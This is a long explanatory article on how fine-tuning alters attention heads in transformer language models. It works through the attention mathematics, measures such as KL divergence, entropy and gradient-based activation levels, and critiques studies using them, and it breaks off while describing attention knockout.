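# How fine-tuning changes attention heads in language models

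## What is an attention head, and what can fine-tuning change in it?

Language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are transformers, which are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. A model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of them, spread over dozens of layers. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection. Then they usually train it again on something narrower, such as following instructions, translating, refusing dangerous requests or solving mathematics problems. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

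Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which changes the behaviour of many heads. Researchers compare models before and after to see whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism, strengthened an existing one, or made an existing one easier to reach. Fine-tuning can alter any stage of a head's work, so the comparison has to start from what a head computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

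A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, and an MLP block, a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

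Neither kind of block replaces a token's vector. Each one adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

residual stream at a token = embedding + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream for every later layer to use, unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues worked out their mathematics on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. The additive structure also holds in full-size models, but the complete accounts of what heads do in the toy models are harder to extend.

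### One head, step by step

The formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at token i. A head owns four weight matrices, and it uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value for each token:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The query of the current token i and the key of token j together give a score, which is their dot product divided by the square root of the key's length d:

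sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. A mask sets the score of every token after i to minus infinity, so that the model cannot read ahead. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

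aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The table of all these weights, with one row for each current token, is the head's attention pattern. Last, the head averages the values using the weights, and the fourth matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream:

head output at token i = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

That last step is described differently in the 2017 design, where the layer joins the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Without that equivalence, it would make little sense to talk about the output of a single head.

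W_Q and W_K affect only the attention pattern, which determines the positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O affect only what it copies from those positions and in what form. Fine-tuning can change either pair without changing the other. In many recent models, though, the heads are not fully separate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) surveys variants such as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A change to a shared key matrix can therefore shift several attention patterns at once.

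### A worked example

Suppose a head at the current token reads from only two earlier tokens, each value is a single number, and W_O is 1. In the base model, the two tokens have equal scores and values of +1 and −1. The head gives each token a weight of one half, so its output is 0.

If fine-tuning changes the scores to 2 and 0, the first weight becomes e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88, and the second becomes 0.12. The output rises to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If fine-tuning instead changes only the values, to 3 and −1, the attention pattern stays the same, but the output becomes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

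| State of the head | Scores | Attention weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Training changes the scores | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | +1, −1 | 0.76 |
| Training changes the values | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | +3, −1 | 1 |

Comparing only attention patterns would reveal the change in scores but miss the change in values, which has the larger effect on the output. Scores can also change without affecting the pattern, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, scores of 7 and 5 give the same weights as 2 and 0.

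Training does not inherently favor changing scores over changing values, or the reverse. Suppose a higher output would reduce the model's error. From the base state, a small increase in either the first token's score or its value raises the output by half that amount. Once the attention weights have reached 0.88 and 0.12, a small increase in the score raises the output by only 0.21 times that amount, while the same increase in the value raises it by 0.88 times. In a real head, training can't change a single score or value in isolation, because both come from matrices that all tokens share. Still, the example gives a reason to expect training to change a mixture of the two.

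### Three things that papers call "activation"

Papers on fine-tuning often report that a head became more "active". The word can refer to the head's attention pattern, its output, or its causal contribution (how much the model's answer depends on the head).

The pattern is the easiest of these to inspect, and also the easiest to read too much into. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Many of its heads put heavy weight on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. But the vectors that the heads copied from that token were short, and the higher the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The weight multiplied by the vector was therefore small, so the heads took in very little from the token. Elhage and colleagues describe the same behavior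 in their toy models, where heads attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches. If fine-tuning moved a head's attention from one of these default tokens to another, the pattern would change a great deal, but the output would hardly change.

Other researchers use "activations" to mean the vectors that heads produce. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) use the vector just before the matrix W_O. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from this vector whether the model had just read a true or a false answer to a question. For many heads the probe did no better than chance, but for the best one it reached 83.3% accuracy, which shows that the head's vector carries information about truth. To test whether the model's own answers depend on that information, they shifted the vectors while the model was running,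 a technique called steering. Comparing this vector between two models would not reveal a change in the head's W_O alone, even though such a change would alter what the head adds to the residual stream.

A head's causal contribution also depends on the rest of the model. In the worked example, if each unit of the head's output adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, the output of 0.76 adds 1.52. If later layers don't use the direction the head writes in, the same output adds nothing. Fine-tuning could therefore make the head important or unimportant by changing only later layers, without changing the head's attention pattern or output.

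Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, use "activated" in this causal sense. They score a head by multiplying its attention weights by the gradient of the loss (the model's error on the task) with respect to those weights. Summed over the two tokens of the worked example, that product equals the head's output times the sensitivity of the loss to that output. The score can therefore rise because the pattern moved, because the values changed, or because later layers came to rely on the head. Their finding that fine-tuning activates more heads is about influence, and it could be true even if the patterns barely moved. The gradient also estimates only the effect of a small change, and removing the head altogether may have a quite different effect.

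*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) makes a finer distinction. It separates whether a head attends to a relation, such as from an ambiguous word to the context that settles its meaning, from whether attention to that relation is necessary or beneficial. The paper tests this by fixing the head's attention weight on the relation. The attention is necessary if performance drops when the weight is held at 0.01, and more attention is beneficial if performance improves when the weight is held at 0.99. A head can meet any one of these three criteria without meeting the others. For example, a head that does not attend to the relation may still improve the translation when it is forced to.

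### Direct and inherited change

The simplest way for training to change a head is to alter its own four matrices, which is direct change. Training can also change the head's queries, keys and values without altering those matrices, which is inherited change. This happens because the head computes all three from the residual stream x, which contains everything that earlier layers have added. If training makes those layers add an extra δ at the current token, the query becomes W_Q(x + δ), which is the old query plus W_Qδ.

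A change in an earlier layer can reproduce the worked example exactly. If the two earlier tokens have keys 1 and 0 and the current token's query is 0, both scores are 0 and the attention weights are equal. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the query rises to 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12. An attention heat map would look the same as it does after training the head directly, even though the head's own parameters haven't changed.

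Elhage and colleagues distinguish the routes by where the earlier output enters the later head. Output that enters through the query (Q-composition) or the key (K-composition) changes the attention pattern, while output that enters through the value (V-composition) changes what the head moves.

The best-known example of a head that depends on earlier ones in this way comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads late in the model, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They pick the right name because of heads in earlier layers. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others, called S-inhibition heads, use that signal to change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". If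 training damaged only the S-inhibition heads, the name movers would start to copy the wrong name even though their own weights hadn't changed. The model also has backup name movers, which copy the name only when researchers switch off the regular ones. Because heads can change roles like this without any training, it is risky to infer a head's importance from what happens when it is removed.

For fine-tuned models, the closest evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it sentences that place objects in labelled boxes, then tested whether each model could name the contents of one box. In all four models, earlier heads passed the position of the right object to the queries of later heads, which attended to the object and retrieved it. The researchers attribute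 the better performance after fine-tuning mainly to richer position information reaching the later heads. This looks like inherited change, but it is hard to be sure that nothing else contributed, because in at least one of the versions training could also have altered the later heads themselves.

In an ordinary fine-tuned model, the two kinds of change are mixed together, and measuring the head's pattern or output cannot separate them. An intervention can separate them, such as running the fine-tuned head on the base model's residual stream for the same text. The text has to be the same because a fine-tuned model generates different answers from its base model, and a head processing a different answer will behave differently even if training changed neither the head nor anything before it.

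### Induction heads and circuits

Induction heads show how thoroughly one head can depend on another. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that it comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines such a head by two properties, which it tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the repeats by having memorised which words go together.

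An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each token some information about the token just before it. The key of "Lovelace" then contains information about "Ada", so the query from the second "Ada" matches it. This mechanism is called K-composition. Because induction heads are defined by their behaviour, fine-tuning could make one fail the induction test by changing only the previous-token head it relies on. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. They have causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones.

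The previous-token head and the induction head together form a small circuit. Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. The model they studied has 144 heads, and their circuit for the Mary and John sentences uses 26 of them, of seven kinds. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling, or ablating, everything outside it and measuring the share of performance that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

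In practice, "everything outside it" often means every other head. Both Wang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues left all MLP blocks running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer makes GPT-2 small fail the task, so the 26 heads cannot perform it alone. A fine-tuned model may therefore have the same circuit of heads as its base model but differ in the MLP blocks that feed them.

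### What the kinds of fine-tuning optimise

Common fine-tuning methods all score the model's outputs, not its attention heads, and the training algorithm adjusts whatever weights help improve the score.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example inputs x with desired outputs y. It raises the probability of each token of the desired output, given the input and the output tokens before it:

maximise Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

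Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or it can train on text the teacher wrote. The second method uses the SFT objective, with y written by the teacher. Developers often use it to train a smaller model on long worked solutions from a strong reasoning model.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. One version fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a fixed copy of the model from before this training.

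Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer receives a reward, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

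With one right answer out of four, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It limits how far one update can go and usually penalizes drifting from the starting model. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces.

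LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a different sort of thing. It restricts which changes to the weights are possible, and it works with any of these objectives. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W₀ and learn an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product has rank at most r, a number chosen before training. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 98,304.

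In their LoRA experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and kept the MLP blocks frozen, so an MLP block's output could change only if its input changed. In one of their GPT-3 set-ups, they adapted only the query and value matrices. Keys could then change only through their inputs, while queries and values could also change directly. They also applied a single low-rank update, BA, to each layer's whole query matrix, which serves all the layer's heads. At rank 4, the direct change to every query in the layer depends on the same four combinations of numbers from the residual stream. Heads in a LoRA-trained layer may therefore change together more because of the training method than because of the task.

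## How much do attention patterns change, and how is the change measured?

Researchers began comparing attention patterns before and after fine-tuning soon after BERT appeared in 2018. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on seven language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each of the model's 144 heads, they wrote the attention pattern as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after fine-tuning. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the head attends to entirely different tokens after fine-tuning. On six of the seven tasks, the last two layers changed most.

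Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers hold the task-specific features behind the better scores, which rose by 35.9 points on average. Their other experiments cast doubt on this. Disabling single heads, by forcing them to attend equally to every token, raised some scores, and disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on one task by 3.2 points. Two heads in the base model had seemingly meaningful patterns, linking words such as "agitated" to the person they describe, but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task. Some heads attended more to nouns or negation words after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible next to those on BERT's special marker tokens. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights, so such shifts would barely change it.

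Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found the same concentration of change in the last layers of a 24-layer BERT. As a control, which many later comparisons lack, they fine-tuned the model twice with the same data and settings but different random seeds, then compared the results. On two large datasets, the two models also differed mainly in their last layers, and on a small one they began to diverge at the ninth layer. Some of the late-layer change in a before-and-after comparison therefore comes from random variation between training runs rather than from the task.

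### KL divergence

Each row of an attention pattern sums to one, so it is a probability distribution over tokens. A standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a is a row in the base model and a′ is the same row in the fine-tuned model, then

KL(a ‖ a′) = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / a′ⱼ)

The result is 0 if the rows are identical and grows without limit as the fine-tuned model withdraws attention from tokens that the base model attended to. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, average this result over all the rows of a head and all the test texts to get one number per head, then average over heads to get one number per layer.

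In the previous section's worked example, training moved the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.88 and 0.12, which gives a KL divergence of 0.43. Swapping the two models gives 0.33, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same direction. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each row is from the average of the two. It is the same in either direction and cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

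KL divergence compares only attention patterns, so it misses changes in the values. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's values reduce the influence of common words by shortening the vectors that heads copy from them. The rarer a word, the longer its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). If fine-tuning reduced the influence of some class of words in this way, no comparison of attention patterns would detect it.

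It is also hard to say what counts as a large divergence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Layer averages ran from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but only from 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. They suggest that larger models need less change because they already have richer features to reuse. Even 7 is very high, since a head that puts all its weight on one token reaches it only if fine-tuning cuts that weight to below 0.001. Either fine-tuning almost completely replaced most of the smaller model's patterns, or a few near-zero weights dominate the average because the logarithm becomes very large for them. The two models also come from different generations of Llama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Nor do the averages show whether the task depends on the layers that change most.

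In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured the divergence in attention between two versions of Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. The two versions shared their training data and differed only in minor details of training, so any divergence no larger than this reference value counted as small. They then compared LLaMA with two instruction-tuned descendants, Vicuna and Alpaca, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Only Vicuna-13B's divergence from LLaMA exceeded the reference. The divergence between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models exceeded it in all three model families, so on plain text instruction tuning changed attention less than changing model size did.

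This method could miss some changes, however. Gao and colleagues averaged the patterns of all heads in a layer before comparing them, so if the only change were that two heads had swapped patterns, the divergence would be zero. When they put a request for a translation or paraphrase in front of each sentence, attention in the deeper layers shifted more in the tuned models than in LLaMA, so comparing the models only on sentences without such requests could also miss change.

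KL divergence shows how much a head's attention weights have changed, but not whether the order of the tokens by weight has changed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore also measures a rank correlation over the most-attended tokens in each row. If both measures are high, the weights have changed but the tokens have largely kept their order. The order differed only marginally between models fine-tuned on clean data and models fine-tuned on corrupted data, even though their behaviour sometimes differed a great deal. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94.4% to 57.7%.

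### Does fine-tuning focus attention?

Entropy describes how widely a head spreads its attention:

H(a) = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 if all the weight is on one token and log N if the weight is spread equally over N tokens. In the worked example, it falls from 0.69 to 0.37, so the head became more focused. Entropy does not depend on which tokens the head attends to. If further training swapped the two weights, from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.12 and 0.88, the entropy would stay the same, but the KL divergence would be 1.52.

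Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, used both measures on GPT-2 small before and after fine-tuning on news summaries. Entropy fell in 62% of the heads, which Mishra interprets as a shift towards selecting important information. The model has 144 heads, so about 55 kept the same entropy or spread their attention more widely. The result comes from one model and one dataset, with no second training run to show how much the share varies by chance. Mishra also had each model write its own summary before collecting the attention maps. If the maps cover those summaries, part of the measured difference comes from differences in the text.

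The paper is less reliable on where the change happened. In one place it lists layers 2, 3 and 5 as the most changed, and in another it lists layers 5 to 8. Its KL divergences are also inconsistent. The highest for a whole layer is 0.024, in layer 2, but the highest for a single head is 0.85. KL divergence is never negative, so the average across the 12 heads in that head's layer must be at least 0.07. The two analyses presumably averaged in different ways, and the layer ranking depends on which analysis the reader trusts.

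Other studies show that fine-tuning does not always sharpen attention. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and varied only how the model's answer was read out. When the classifier saw only the final vector of a special first token, attention entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. When it saw the average over all tokens, entropy barely moved, with a slight fall in the last layer. The paper's explanation is that the special token had to attend more broadly in the first version because it had to collect information from the whole sentence.

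The amount of change may also depend on how long the model is trained. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B to summarise a text in a single vector. After about 100 steps, the last token's attention had moved from the words of the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car" in the test sentence "a man is driving a car". After thousands more steps, its attention had become more uniform again, and the vectors were worse. The paper illustrates these shifts with a few sentences, but comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss a stage in between when attention was more focused.

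Entropy also depends on the length of the text. Its maximum is 4.2 for 64 tokens and 6.9 for 1,024, so a model that learns to write longer answers can show higher entropy even if its heads have not become less selective. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the entropy by log N, its maximum for N tokens. As checks, it also computes entropy over only the k largest weights or the first 256 positions. However, it averages the attention patterns of a layer's heads before computing entropy, which can hide how selective each head is. If two heads each attend entirely to a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average pattern has an entropy of 0.69.

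### The first token, and what heads read besides it

In modern language models, the first token of the text can dominate all of these measures, because heads put a large share of their attention on it whatever it is. This pattern is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3, and found that 99.0% of heads in Llama3-8B had one. The first token's value vectors were short, like those of BERT's separator token, so most of this attention carried little information.

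Gu and colleagues found that instruction tuning had little effect on attention sinks. In the chat version of Llama3-8B, 98.9% of heads had a sink. In Mistral-7B, however, the share fell from 97.5% to 88.3%, which may not be negligible. Counting heads above a threshold can also miss large changes, because a head whose weight on the first token drops from 0.90 to 0.60 still counts as having a sink.

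A single KL divergence figure cannot distinguish a change in how a head divides its attention among words from a change in how much attention those words get in total. Suppose that a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to a word A and 0.02 to a word B. If fine-tuning swaps the weights of A and B, the KL divergence is only 0.08, even though the head now attends more to B than to A. If the first token's weight instead falls to 0.60 and A and B rise to 0.32 and 0.08, the KL divergence is 0.23. In this case A still gets four times as much attention as B, but their combined weight has quadrupled.

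Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, separate the two by leaving the first token out. They choose a type of token pair, such as a word attending to an identical word, and compute

share = attention on pairs of that type / all attention except that on the first token

This measure detects the swap between A and B but not the fourfold increase. Unlike KL divergence and entropy, it also shows what the attention moved towards.

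Perlman and colleagues applied it to RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA to score how well a document answers a search query. They compared RankLLaMA with the base model on 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant documents. The clearest change was that document words attended more to query words throughout layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers, though individual heads varied widely. Attention between identical words generally fell from layer 11 onward, except in the last layer.

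That last finding is surprising, because matching the words of a query is the oldest method in text search. The measure may partly explain it. A token that attends to itself counts as a match, so the fall may partly reflect tokens attending less to themselves. The measure also ignores matches in meaning, such as "car" with "automobile". When Perlman and colleagues counted only attention from document words to identical query words, the change in attention closely tracked how much the LoRA updates in each group of layers contributed to ranking quality (a rank correlation of 0.92). The model may therefore match words less overall but more selectively, between document and query. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational.

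### The activation level

None of these measures takes account of whether the model's answer depends on the attention. The gradient-based score of Zhao and colleagues, which they call the activation level, does. With L for the loss, it is

activation level = average over examples of Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂aᵢⱼ

In the worked example, this measure equals g times the head's output, where g is the change in loss per unit of output. The table compares this measure with the other two.

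| What fine-tuning changes | KL divergence | Entropy | Activation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, so that the weights go from 0.50, 0.50 to 0.88, 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.37 | 0 → 0.76g |
| Values, from +1, −1 to +3, −1 | 0 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0 → 1.00g |
| Only later layers, which come to use the 0.76 output twice as much | 0 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.76g → 1.52g |
| Scores again, so that the weights 0.88, 0.12 swap | 1.52 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.76g → −0.76g |

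Only the activation level reflects all four changes. It can be negative, as in the last row, because Zhao and colleagues' formula contains no absolute values, although they describe the measure in terms of them. As a result, a head that reduces the loss on half of the examples and increases it equally on the other half has an average of zero and looks inactive. The gradient also tends to shrink as the model becomes more confident in the right answers, so successful training can lower the activation level of every head even if no head has changed its role.

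Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B on seven tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, Code Search Net contains Python code, and SGSM contains mathematics problems that the model solves by writing code. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande test reasoning about ordinary text. The researchers used three statistics to describe how activation levels vary across heads. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all heads are equally active and close to 1 if one head has all the activation. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few values are extreme.

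| Model | Gini, before → after | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95 → 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241 → 131 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 51 → 24 |

Activity became more even across heads in all three models, although the kurtosis shows that a few heads were still far more active than the rest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selectively activates the heads a task needs.

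### Is the activation selective?

If training had strengthened only a few heads selected for a task, activity would normally have become more concentrated, not more even. Zhao and colleagues explain the evenness by saying that activation levels rose across many heads, but the three statistics cannot establish this, because none of them changes when every level doubles. For example, four heads with levels of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.52. Halving the strongest head's level lowers the coefficient to 0.38, and so does doubling the other three. The fall in Llama3-8B could therefore mean that quiet heads became more active, that dominant heads became less active, or both.

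The better evidence for selection comes from comparing tasks. The activation patterns of different tasks resembled each other less after fine-tuning, and the tasks fell into two groups, one of mathematics and code and the other of reasoning about text. Both findings can be true, since each task may involve more heads than before while the tasks differ more in which heads they involve. But the comparison lacks a control like that of Hao and colleagues. Two models trained on the same task with different random seeds would also differ somewhat, and unless that difference is measured, it is hard to say how much of the difference between tasks comes from the tasks themselves.

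Zhao and colleagues also argue that a complex task combines the patterns of simpler ones. They took the change in every head's activation level after training on SGSM and fitted it as a weighted sum of the changes after training on simpler tasks:

change on complex task = α₁ × change on task 1 + α₂ × change on task 2 + … + error

GSM8K and Code Search Net gave the best fit, with an R² of 0.97, so they accounted for 97% of the variation across heads. In a second experiment, the complex task was a set of instructions that needed both logical reasoning and programming. Instructions that needed only one of these skills gave the best fit, with an R² of 0.95.

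A shift common to all fine-tuning could produce figures this high without any combination of skills. For instance, training on almost any dataset teaches a model to expect a certain format, which may affect the same heads every time. If 98% of the variation in each task's changes were common to all tasks and the remaining 2% were unrelated, any two tasks would predict a third with an R² of 0.97. The falling correlations between tasks suggest that the changes are not entirely common, but they do not show how large the common part is. Subtracting the average change over all tasks before fitting would test this directly.

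The choice of tasks is more persuasive than the 0.97. Each experiment had six simpler tasks or skills, which form 15 possible pairs, and both times the best fit came from the pair a person would have chosen. A common shift alone would not explain that. However, SGSM overlaps heavily with its two predictors because it consists of school mathematics problems like those in GSM8K, with answers in code. Similar text may activate similar heads even if the model is not combining separate skills.

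Zhao and colleagues also tracked activation patterns during training and found that they changed fastest in the first steps. The patterns of OPT-6.7B, the weakest model, changed most, especially on the difficult MATH problems. The researchers infer that a model with enough prior knowledge can adapt to a task from few examples. That is plausible, but the activation level includes the gradient of the loss, and the loss usually falls fastest at the start of training. The early change could therefore come largely from the gradient rather than from the attention weights. Plotting the KL divergence over the same steps would show how much the attention weights moved.

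### Using activation patterns to choose training data

If activation patterns reflect the skills that a task needs, they should help researchers choose training data. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MathBench, a set of school mathematics questions in Chinese, using Llama models that had seen relatively little Chinese. They used 100 of their 358 questions for training. With the fitting method, they selected two related datasets, GSM8K for mathematics in English and RefGPT for facts in Chinese, and used the coefficients to decide how much of each to include in a mixture. They trained each model first on the mixture and then on the 100 questions.

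| Accuracy on MathBench (%) | Llama-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.7 | 29.1 | 50.4 |
| 100 MathBench questions only | 31.8 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Mixture in random proportions, then the 100 questions | 33.8 | 34.5 | 51.2 |
| Mixture in fitted proportions, then the 100 questions | 36.8 | 40.7 | 55.0 |

The fitted mixture scored highest for every model, 3 to 6 points above the random one. The test set had only 258 questions, so a 3-point gap is about eight answers, roughly the sampling error on each score. Agreement across three models makes luck a less likely explanation. But the random mixtures used the same two datasets, so the experiment tested only the proportions, not whether activation patterns are a better way to choose datasets than common sense. For a test of mathematics in Chinese, someone using common sense would also choose English mathematics and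 Chinese text.

A second experiment used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues treated mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in turn as a private domain with only a few questions available. From the other subjects, they selected the questions whose activation patterns best matched those few. With 500 selected questions, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 39.1%, compared with 34.7% for 500 random ones. Llama3-8B improved much less, from 56.8% to 57.5%, and random questions lowered its accuracy slightly, to 56.2%. Selecting questions this way clearly helped, at least for the weaker model. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with the simpler method of choosing questions whose wording resembles the target's, which might have found many of the same ones.

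## How can a change in behaviour be traced to particular heads?

Comparing attention patterns or gradients can suggest which heads matter in a fine-tuned model. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on a head, researchers alter that head while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The methods differ mainly in how much of the head's computation they alter.

### Disabling a head

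The simplest intervention is ablation. In zero ablation, researchers replace the head's output with zeros. In mean ablation, they replace it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of training for reasoning, explain the difference by splitting a head's output on a text x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output and δ(x) is what the text x adds to it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). In either case, the fall in the model's score measures how much the score depended on what was removed.

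*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats an earlier warning that zeroing a component's output can break a model even when the component is unimportant for the task. Suppose a head always writes a value between 4 and 6 in some direction, with a mean of 5, and later layers have adapted to this. Mean ablation replaces the value with 5, which changes it by at most 1. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which changes it by about 5 and gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training.

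The usual remedy is mean ablation, but it needs reference texts that resemble the test texts. Park and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics problems, which vary widely in length and content. Disabling five heads from the circuit of a small reasoning model lowered its score from about 60 to about 50, and so did disabling five heads from the base model's circuit. They decided that mean ablation separated the two groups too poorly and used zero ablation instead, treating a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. But the two groups may have mattered about equally, in which case zero ablation would separate them partly by how badly it disrupts the model.

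A gentler option is to change only the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The head still copies information forward, but the text's content no longer affects which tokens it attends to.

Attention knockout is narrower still. Researchers set a head's attention to a chosen set of tokens K to zero and rescale the remaining weights so that they again sum to one:

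new aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (1 − Σₘ aᵢₘ), for j outside K, with the sum over the tokens m in K

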